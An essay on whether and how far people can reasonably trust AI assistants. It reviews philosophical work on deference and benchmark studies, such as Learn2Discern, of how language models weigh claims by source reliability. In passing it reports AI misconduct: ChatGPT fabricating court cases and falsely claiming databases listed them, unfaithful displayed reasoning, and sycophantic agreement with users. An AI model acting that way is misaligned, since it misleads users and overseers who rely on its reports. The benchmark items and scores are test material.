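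Alvin Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence for deciding which expert to trust. A novice can grade some past answers even in a field she doesn't know, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things gives the novice a reason to believe claims that she can't check yet.

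### The same evidence applied to a chatbot

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examined five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argued that these methods work badly for chatbots. The methods overlap with Goldman's list.

A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model learns the style from physicists' texts and can reproduce it whether or not the content is right, so Magnus concluded that style is no longer a sign of knowledge. Goldman's test of who answers objections better has the same weakness, because an assistant can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

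Readers can still reject answers that are obviously wrong. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone could tell from the thesis's name that this was wrong. But a plausible answer may be a good guess that the chatbot doesn't label as one. The woman with the heartburn drug can check that 13 is 30% more than 10, but not whether the researchers properly accounted for the patients' other illnesses.

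Magnus held that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, even if the answers agree. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one lawyer asked ChatGPT if the cases existed, it answered that legal databases listed them, though it could not search them.

Magnus also argued that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk about the world but no independent model of the world. He compared it to a program trained on chess commentary, which might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move. His examples come from 2023, and this part of the argument is now dated, since he wrote that accurate quotation requires looking up the source, and current assistants can do that. Test scores have also become a kind of credential for models. A pharmacist's exam tests a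 small part of her field, but it is informative because people who pass usually know much of the rest. Whether this is also true of language models has to be established separately.

Magnus's list omits conflicts of interest. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer of these than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But the companies that train them do face such pressure. They want users to come back, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them. An assistant can also hide its sources' interests. If the woman opened the law firm's page herself, she would see who was warning her about the drug and why. An answer that combines sources leaves this out unless the assistant names the firm.

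People usually test a source by asking about something they already know and, if the answers are right, trusting it a little further. This works for most sources because their reliability is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's own knowledge does. However, Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but gave terrible answers about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention. Developers also change their chatbots between conversations, so a user's good experience may have been with a different model.

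Magnus's argument mainly concerns what one user can find out from the chat window, and he did not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust a chatbot. Researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish the results, so a novice can check its track record without testing it herself. She then depends on the researchers as well, but Hardwig defended that kind of dependence.

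### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the woman has good evidence that her assistant interprets medical studies better than she does. She still has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that she should give it none. Zagzebski's "preemption thesis", adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, is that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. A person can treat someone as an authority in this way only if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer herself.

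Lange sets out a version for AI in order to criticize it. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. The system is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. I want to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false.
3. If I mix my own judgment with the system's answer, I will sometimes depart from that answer, and I will usually be wrong when I do.
4. Therefore, I should adopt the system's answer and set my own reasons aside.

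The third step doesn't follow from the first, because a system that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong in most of the cases where a user has a specific reason to disagree.

Lange argues that AI strengthens three standard objections to preemption. First, authorities can overlook something a layperson knows, and an AI system's strong record may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. Second, people can get stuck with bad authorities, and an AI system may shape what its users read while giving few signs of failure, such as hesitation. Third, a person who drops her own reasons may get none in return if the system gives only a verdict. This third objection applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons when asked. But Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning current models display is often a plausible explanation of an answer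 rather than a faithful record of how the model reached it.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) raises a further problem with deference when the person and the authority already agree. To defer, a nurse who understands why a drug is safe would have to replace that understanding with the bare fact that an authority shares her view.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an AI system's output is one reason among others. In practice, users should defer to a system of proven reliability unless at least one of four conditions holds:

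- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these applies, the user defers, so the rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Lange also thought few systems in 2025 justified this default. Some narrow medical imaging tools came close.

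The best defense of preemption is that if an authority is much better than you at judging a question, mixing in your own judgment makes you less likely to be right. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she could. She should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly. If she adds her own interpretation anyway, she counts the same evidence twice and evaluates it less competently the second time.

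When a user mixes her own hunch with an AI system's answer, the harm depends on how much weight she gives the hunch. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, her hunches are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the system says "yes" and her hunch is "no", the odds in favor of "yes" are (95 ÷ 5) × (40 ÷ 60), or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If she weighs her hunch correctly, it lowers her confidence from 95% to 93% and never changes her answer. Mixing makes her less accurate only if she overrates her hunch. Preemption, which means adopting the system's answer in place of her own judgment, is therefore a sensible rule for people who can't tell how good their own judgment is.

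The reply also assumes that the authority had the layperson's evidence. A doctor who examines the woman learns that she already has mild kidney disease, but an assistant may have only her one-line question. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. This would settle much of the dispute in practice, because the woman could include her reasons in the question and then defer to the answer. But this works only if the assistant gives those reasons their proper weight, and assistants tend to agree too readily with what users already think. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey (2016) argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

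### Trusting a person and relying on an instrument

People debating preemption treat an AI system as if it could be an authority in the way a doctor is. Many philosophers separate trust from reliance because trust can be betrayed, as when a doctor lies to a patient, while reliance can only be disappointed, as when a thermometer breaks.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that we can rely on AI but not trust it. Scientists constantly use results from colleagues that they cannot check, which is acceptable because those colleagues are responsible for their work and subject to peer review and other controls. Scientists also rely on instruments, but normally somebody understands the instrument and is responsible for it. Nobody can hold an AI application responsible, and many are so complex that nobody fully understands how they reach their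 results. Koskinen concludes that reliance on them is blind. Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. Philip Nickel, whom Koskinen cites, takes trusting a machine to mean believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI deserves neither kind of trust. A trustworthy informant must at least believe what she tells people. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe what she taught. Pritchard holds that generative AI doesn't understand its output, so it can't believe or disbelieve it.

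Pritchard thinks an AI system is not a trustworthy instrument, because it is "unsafe", meaning that its answers could easily have been false. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump is reliable but unsafe. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a newspaper. In Pritchard's view, a belief held solely because an AI system produced it can't amount to knowledge, though one based on an AI answer combined with independent checking can.

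An AI system's answer is safe if it could not easily have been false, and that depends on the question. An assistant will name the capital of France correctly however a user phrases the question, but its answer about a rare drug interaction may change from one attempt to the next. Pritchard therefore moves too quickly from the fact that AI systems sometimes invent things to the conclusion that their answers in general are unsafe. Asking again in different words is a rough test of safety, although it won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

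For the woman's decision about her pills, how likely the answer is to be correct matters more than whether it counts as knowledge. The difference between trust and reliance matters most after something goes wrong. She can demand an explanation from a careless pharmacist, but she would have to turn to the company behind an AI assistant if the assistant made a mistake.

### Whether reliability is enough

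Reliabilists, of whom Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it generally produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about optics. By this standard, a user can be justified in believing an accurate assistant. Marchal and colleagues accept the same principle for AI systems, which in their view need not understand truth as long as they track it reliably.

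It is hard to say, however, which process has to be reliable for deference to be reasonable. Suppose an assistant is right on 99% of common questions and 59% of rare ones, and 90% of all questions are common. It is right 95% of the time overall (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%). A user with a rare question could describe her process as "asking the assistant", which is reliable, or as "asking the assistant about something rare", which is barely better than a coin flip if the answer is yes or no. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. In practice, the narrower description is the better guide, provided that someone has measured the assistant's accuracy on that kind of question.

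In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) considers reliability necessary but insufficient for the highest form of knowledge, which also requires reasons that the person can give. An engineer can use the Pythagorean theorem without proving it, but only because others worked through a proof. Hila argues that language models transmit conclusions that people have already justified. If people stop working through reasons because correct answers are easy to get, fewer will be able to correct or add to what the models transmit.

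Hila asks people to apply the full standard in their own field and, for claims they can't evaluate, to keep evaluating the reliability of the source, so not everyone needs reasons for everything. An epidemiologist who accepts an AI summary of the kidney study without checking it may therefore be at fault, while a patient who does the same is not.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. The user has an answer and feels that she knows something, but nobody has judged whether the evidence supports it. They hold that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, and that better models make it more dangerous because their output is more persuasive.

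One premise of their argument is that language models cannot monitor their own uncertainty at all. Marchal and colleagues disagree in part, reporting early signs of this ability in the most advanced models, though these models are often wrong about the limits of their knowledge.

The claim that accurate answers are still harmful is also hard to reconcile with ordinary reliance on experts, since Hardwig's patient doesn't evaluate the medical evidence either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the patient's doctor did evaluate it, can defend the conclusion and faces consequences for mistakes. But people also did much of the evaluating in the heartburn case, where researchers analyzed the data and regulators reviewed the drug. The assistant then chooses whom to believe and words the answer. The worry about Epistemia is most convincing for those two steps, where there may be no person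 who can defend the result.

### Three conditions for a trustworthy system

Marchal and colleagues propose three conditions that combine reliability with some of what its critics demand.

The first condition for reasonable deference is demonstrable competence. A system should know the facts in its field, distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keep its knowledge current, and check the information it receives, including information from other AI systems. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence for each field before developers deploy such systems widely.

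The second is falsifiability, which means that people can examine a system's claims and show when they are wrong. On request, the system should not only link to a source but also explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would change its answer.

The third is "epistemically virtuous" behavior, which means that the system avoids false statements, is honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revises its beliefs when the evidence changes. This standard applies to the system's behavior, whatever its inner states.

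In the heartburn case, a competent assistant would recognize that an observational study can't establish the cause. To be falsifiable, it would disclose that its figure came from the press release and that a randomized trial could overturn its conclusion. A virtuous assistant would also admit that it couldn't open the journal article.

The second condition would give users the signs of failure that Lange finds missing and some of the reasons that Hila demands. It is also the hardest to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that it requires major advances in understanding how models work, and that the relevant methods may not scale to the largest ones. They also cite evidence that people given complex explanations either ignore them or trust the system more just because it offers one. An audit trail may therefore be more useful to a regulator or a pharmacist than to the woman herself. Marchal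 and colleagues add that human experts are credible partly because of institutions such as peer review and because of penalties for dishonesty, and that AI systems will need equivalents.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a woman believes an assistant's answer to a medical question. The assistant is right on 95% of such questions, and its wrong answers look exactly like its right ones. A reliabilist would say her belief is justified. Zagzebski's condition supports deferring because the woman would do worse on her own, and Lange's rule also supports it unless one of his exceptions applies. Pritchard would deny that she knows the answer, but she can still be 95% confident in it.

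Suppose a patient asks an AI system 20 medical questions a year and can expect about one wrong answer. Reading the answers more carefully won't help her find it, because wrong answers look the same as correct ones. She can instead choose which answers to check by how much harm a mistake could do. If only three of the questions concern something that could seriously harm her, she can check those answers with three calls to her pharmacist.

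In the second case, two chatbots give the same answer, but they learned from the same texts. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be right 80% of the time, and the second chatbot would have added nothing. Now suppose the second agrees with the first on 90% of the questions the first gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. An answer they agree on is then right 86% of the time.

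Disagreement is more informative. In the last example, the two disagree on 16% of questions and each is right on only half of those, so the user knows she needs another source. By Goldman's reasoning, a second adviser is most useful if he has separate evidence or has critically examined the first one's reasons. A chatbot that retrieves the journal article could add something to the answer of one that used only the press release, even if both were trained on the same texts.

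In the third case, the system has an excellent record, but only on other topics. Suppose the woman is an accountant who has checked her assistant's answers about tax for two years and found almost no mistakes. Under Lange's rule, she should not defer to it on the kidney study, because she has not tested it in that field. Zagzebski's condition isn't met either, unless she has reason to think that the assistant's judgment on medical questions is better than her own.

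Her experience still shows that the assistant can read a technical document and report it accurately, which also matters for medicine. But she has mostly asked about rules that the tax authority publishes on its website, so the assistant rarely had to choose between good and bad sources. For the kidney study, it has to choose among a regulator, a press release and a law firm, and two years of correct tax answers are weak evidence that it will choose well.

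## Calibrated trust in sources and how a model is tested for it

Calibrated source trust means giving each source the weight its reliability warrants. To answer the kidney question well, an assistant has to weigh the regulator, the press release and the law firm in this way. When the answer is a number, the right weight for each source can be calculated.

### How much weight a source deserves

Suppose someone has an estimate (the prior), reads a source's claim and settles on a new estimate (the posterior). The ideal posterior is:

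posterior = prior + w × (claim − prior)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + source error variance)

A standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error, and a variance is the square of the standard deviation. The weight w is the value that the weight of advice should have, according to the formula.

Suppose a model's prior estimate is 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and a source claims 60. If the source's error has a standard deviation of 5, the claim should get a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the model should answer 56. If the error has a standard deviation of 20, the weight should be 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the answer should be 44. A model that answers 50 in both cases is uncalibrated, because it gives the more accurate source too little weight and the less accurate one too much.

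For any weight w, the expected squared error of the posterior is (1 − w)² × prior variance + w² × source error variance. The formula gives the w that minimizes this sum.

| Source's error | Weight given | Error of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 (calibrated) | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 (calibrated) | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11.2 |

Someone who ignored both sources would have an error of 10, so moving halfway toward the bad source is worse than not reading it.

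The right weight also depends on how much the reader already knows. If the prior's standard deviation were 40 instead of 10, the right weight for the bad source would be 0.8, because even poor information helps someone who is mostly guessing. So giving a source a low weight doesn't by itself show good judgment.

The formula assumes that the source's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the errors in the prior. A law firm that always exaggerates breaks the first assumption, and a reader should correct for the exaggeration before weighing the firm's claim. The second assumption fails if a model is weighing a report from the same outlet it learned its prior from, because the same mistake could then appear in both the prior and the report.

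Bayes' rule plays the same role for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The source's answer should multiply the odds of that option by 3r ÷ (1 − r). A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 27. One that is right 25% of the time leaves them unchanged, and one that is right less often should lower them.

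People come close to this ideal in some tasks. When sight and touch disagree, people give more weight to whichever is more reliable, and *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) cites experiments in which they often nearly matched an ideal Bayesian observer. Judging a newspaper is harder because people get much less feedback on which newspapers were right than on whether their senses were.

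Source discernment is a weaker standard than calibration because it requires only that a model change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. A model would pass if it gave weights of 0.51 and 0.49 to the two sources above, even though the correct weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Researchers usually test discernment because they don't need to know either source's variance to do so.

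### How Learn2Discern works

In July 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues published Learn2Discern, a test of source discernment with 4,248 questions that have numeric answers. Some come from existing sets of trivia and common-sense questions, and 248 are real search queries whose answers the researchers looked up by hand. The rest concern obscure statistics that models are unlikely to have memorized, such as the share of Americans in 1973 who thought of God as a judge.

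The researchers paired these questions with 132 news outlets, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) provided the reliability scores, which combine the ratings of several organizations. The researchers created each claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They assigned claims to outlets regardless of reliability, so a reputable outlet was as likely to be wrong in the test as a disreputable one.

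In a trial with invented numbers, the question might be how many pupils per teacher a country had in 1984, where the true answer (T) is 40.

1. The researchers ask the question, and the model answers 50. This is its prior, P₁.
2. They double the truth to get a claim (C) of 80 and tell the model that a certain outlet "said the answer is 80. What do you think now?"
3. The model answers 65. This is its posterior, P₂.

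The size of the update is Δ = |P₁ − P₂| = 15. The claim's "improvement" is I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T| = 10 − 40 = −30. It is negative because the claim is further from the truth than the model's first answer was. Ashkinaze and colleagues compute these measures from many such trials:

- **Source discernment** is the rank correlation between Δ and the outlet's reliability. It is 1 if larger updates always go with more reliable outlets, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.
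- **Reliability propensity** is the probability that Δ is larger for the more reliable of two outlets, given the same question and the same multiplier. A tie counts as half.
- **Truth discernment** is the rank correlation between Δ and I. It is high if a model moves more for claims that would bring it closer to the truth.
- **Correct defense** is the share of trials in which a model that started with the right answer kept it when an outlet made a false claim.

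If a less reliable outlet had also claimed 80 and the model had moved from 50 to 60, it would have shifted its answer by 10 instead of 15. The two answers together would count in the model's favor on reliability because it shifted less for the less reliable outlet, although both answers are further from the truth than 50.

### How the 13 models scored

The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials. The table shows six of the 13 models under the plain prompt.

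| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Across all models, the size of the update correlated at 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are so small that an outlet's name made little difference.

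Newer models were better at judging claims but not at judging outlets. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Larger models also usually had higher truth discernment than smaller ones. Two of the four larger models had significantly higher source discernment as well, but neither scored above 0.06. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, whereas judging an outlet requires knowledge about it that training may not supply.

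They also sorted all the trials by outcome:

| First answer | What the model did | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved toward the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |

The outlets' claims made the answer worse in about 30% of trials and better in 21%. But about four in five claims in the test were false by design, while real outlets, including most bad ones, get far more than a fifth of their numbers right. These results therefore don't show that web search makes assistants less accurate.

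Models made better use of claims on question sets where their first answers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.58). They were also much less accurate about countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. So models may be worst at telling good information from bad where they most need outside information.

### Misjudging outlets and ignoring one's own judgment

A model can fail at source discernment because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to update more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outlets' real scores, so they had a moderate idea of which outlets were reliable. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they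 only partly followed those ratings.

The 0.46 may overstate how much models acted on their view of the outlet. They rated the outlet after seeing the claim, so an absurd claim could have led them both to rate the outlet low and to keep their first answer. The ratings would then partly measure how plausible the claim was.

Source discernment rose from an average of about 0.04 under the plain prompt to 0.09 under this one, which is still very low. Asking models to reason step by step improved truth discernment, and asking them to check whether their first answer was right improved correct defense. A prompt that described Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but models then moved too far in general and gave up more correct answers.

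Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions for assistants that search the web because they add little overhead. It is less clear whether they make the final answers more accurate. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were and then rewrote its answers. Its score on a set of questions about common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

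### What users say they want

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 299 American chatbot users, matched to the US population in age and sex, whether chatbots should follow the principles behind the test. On a scale from 1 to 9, 96% rated the principle that a chatbot should shift more toward claims from reliable sources above the midpoint. This figure covers only the 144 people in the second round, because the example used in the first round had a small error. The share was 93% for shifting more toward claims that are closer to the truth and 84% for keeping a correct answer. Between 74% and 88% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke one of these principles.

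These answers are weak evidence about what users would do. Hardly anyone would object to a chatbot moving closer to the truth, and many people in Pew's survey kept getting news from chatbots they knew were sometimes inaccurate. Users also can't tell whether a chatbot breaks these principles, since they rarely learn what it would have answered before it searched.

The principle about keeping correct answers is also less straightforward than it sounds, because a model isn't told which of its answers are correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge an update by the evidence the model had at the time. A model that follows good evidence to a wrong answer has still updated reasonably. By that standard, abandoning some of the correct answers in the table may have been reasonable.

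### Why a score near zero is hard to interpret

Even an ideal reasoner would score well below 1 on source discernment as Learn2Discern measures it. An update equals the weight given to the source multiplied by the gap between its claim and the reasoner's first answer. If a reliable outlet has a weight of 0.8 and its claim is 5 away from the first answer, the update is 4. If an unreliable outlet has a weight of 0.2 and its claim is 60 away, the update is 12. The reasoner updates more on the unreliable outlet's claim despite weighing both outlets correctly.

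The gaps also differ greatly between questions, because Δ is in each question's own units. A question about a national economy can produce an update in the billions, while one about a percentage can't exceed 100. If half the outlets deserve a weight of 0.8 and half 0.2, and the gaps vary between questions with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an ideal reasoner would score about 0.3, still far above 0.06. The correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings suggests that the measure can detect a strong effect.

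Reliability propensity largely avoids this problem by comparing outlets on the same question and claim, but ties pull it toward 0.5. The models did not change their answer in nearly half of all trials, and a pair in which neither answer changes is a tie. A score of 0.52 would mean that the more reliable outlet won 53% of the untied pairs if 40% of all pairs were ties, or 60% if 80% were ties. Some ties are also correct, because a model that is certain of an answer should not change it for any outlet.

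Truth discernment has a different problem, because a model can score above or below zero without responding to whether claims are true. Suppose a model's first answer to the question about pupils per teacher is 50, the true answer is 40, and the model always moves halfway to the claim. It would make its smallest update for the true claim, 40, and its largest for the least accurate one, 120, so its truth discernment over the five claims would be −0.82. If its first answer had been 200, the same habit would have given a score of +0.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.25 may therefore reflect a habit of moving a fixed share of the way to any claim rather than a preference for false ones.

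The most serious doubt concerns the reliability scores. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, uses nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, they include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and keeps news separate from opinion. These criteria measure journalistic practice and may be poor predictors of whether an outlet would correctly report how many pupils per teacher Angola had in 1984. If reputable outlets had a typical error of 9 on such statistics and disreputable ones 11, and the model's prior had a standard deviation of 10, the model should give the outlets' figures weights of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, with the rest on its prior. A calibrated model would therefore treat the two kinds of outlet almost alike and get a poor score.

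The ratings also have limits. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used rater, as contested and centered on the English-speaking world. Lin and colleagues' combined score reduces the influence of any one rater, but it doesn't correct any errors the raters share.

This doubt doesn't fully excuse the models. If an outlet's name is weak evidence about an old statistic, its popularity should not matter either, yet popularity mattered slightly more than reliability. The 0.41 and 0.46 also show that models with a view about the outlets didn't fully apply it even when the prompt told them to.

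All 132 outlets were news sites, so the test also doesn't show whether models can tell a regulator from a law firm, which may be easier. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites research in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media. *The SMeL Test* (2025) covers a wider range of texts, from encyclopedia entries to fan fiction, and checks whether models ignore the unreliable ones.

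Finally, models discount hearsay, and "a certain newspaper said so" may sound like hearsay from the user, but this doesn't seem to explain why models ignored the outlets in Learn2Discern. Jhang asked models how likely a statement was before and after giving them new information, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less after "Someone said that". Ashkinaze and colleagues told two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, that the models themselves had searched the web and found the outlet's claim, but source discernment still stayed between 0.00 and 0.04.

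### Newer models and stated track records

The newest model in Learn2Discern is GPT-5, and several later models do much better on a cleaner version of the task. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, the other in 4 of 8. They then swapped the track records and left everything else unchanged. In separate prompts, they asked which source had the better record and which claim the model would support.

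A source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin flip, so only the other source provides evidence, which favors its claim by 7 to 1. A good reasoner would always side with that source and always change sides after the swap, for an effect of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap on its choice |
|---|---|---|
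| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Every model in the table could identify the source with the better record, but some hardly used that information. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same failure to apply a judgment, but here doubtful ratings can't explain the scores. The failure is no longer universal. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the track records, while GPT-6 Sol followed them every time.

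Instructions helped here too, at least in larger models. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in the prompt for two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The effect of the swap rose from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. When they set out the facts as a structured record and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached about 65 points in both. A model with 9 billion parameters still did not use the track records.

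Shapira and colleagues found discernment in four other recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added to the prompt that a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90% had chosen a wrong option. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

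The models still differed greatly in how much they trusted anyone. In a related comparison, where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Both models adopted the credible source's suggestions more often than the user's, so both pass a test of discernment. But Opus 5 rarely accepted good corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything. Shapira and colleagues also found that prompts meant to make models agree less with users made them less likely to accept corrections from credible sources.

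These results are some evidence against the premise that AI systems fail to weigh sources by their reliability, but only when the text states how reliable each source is. Web pages don't come with a record of 7 correct reports out of 8, so an assistant answering the kidney question has to judge from a page's name and contents how far to trust it.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models can judge a source from its contents. Six models were shown a workplace chat in which four people gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One person described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error about 50 times too small for the sample. When told to review that message alone, all six models nearly always spotted the impossible margin of error. When the models had to combine the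 four estimates, impossible statistics still gave the source about three-quarters as much extra influence as valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley adapted the weight of advice by replacing the first answer with the other people's average. By this measure, GPT-5.4 gave the source a weight of 0.58 when its statistics were valid and 0.48 when they were impossible. When given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, the models trusted both impossible and valid statistics less, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism. The term fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights fell by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones. It fits GPT-5.4 less well, since its weights fell by 0.22 and 0.04.

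### Testing calibration itself

Even GPT-6 Sol's perfect score doesn't establish calibration. A model that is 51% sure of the better source's claim makes the same choice as one that is 88% sure, but only the second has the right degree of confidence. To test calibration, researchers have to compare the actual shift in a model's confidence with the correct shift.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, gave a model advice of stated accuracy and compared the change in its confidence with the change required by Bayes' rule. When the advice contradicted the model's answer, its confidence changed 2.6 times as much as it should have. For example, if confidence should have fallen from 80% to 70%, it would have fallen to about 54%. When the advice agreed with the model's answer, its confidence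 changed only 1.1 times as much as it should have.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small open models on questions with four options. They asked each question hundreds of times to see how often a model chose each option, first without a hint and then with one such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". A professor's hint moved the models more than a friend's, but a friend's moved them about as much as a dog's. A hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy of 25%, which is chance with four options, should have had no effect, and a hint from one with 0% accuracy should have ruled the option out. In both cases, the two models in this part of the study chose the suggested option more often than they did without a hint. They chose X less often when the hint said "the answer is not (X)", but they failed to infer from a stated accuracy of 0% that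 a hint was evidence against the option. The models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the results may not hold for those.

Another approach is to estimate the variances in the formula from a model's own mistakes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models estimated a quantity from an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly. The researchers measured each model's errors with the image alone and with the sentence alone, calculated the ideal weights from those errors, and compared them with the weights the model used. All six models increased the image's weight when they should have. But their average weights for the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The models that read the image worst fell furthest below their ideal.

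A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well it combines sources. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 mini made very small errors on the tasks but combined text and images less efficiently than other models.

The same method could turn Learn2Discern into a test of calibration. Researchers would estimate the prior's variance from how far a model's first answers to similar questions usually are from the truth. They would then vary only the outlet, divide each update by the gap to get the weight, and compare it with the ideal. Suppose three outlets deserve weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The comparison would show that a model giving them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 had perfect discernment but poor calibration.

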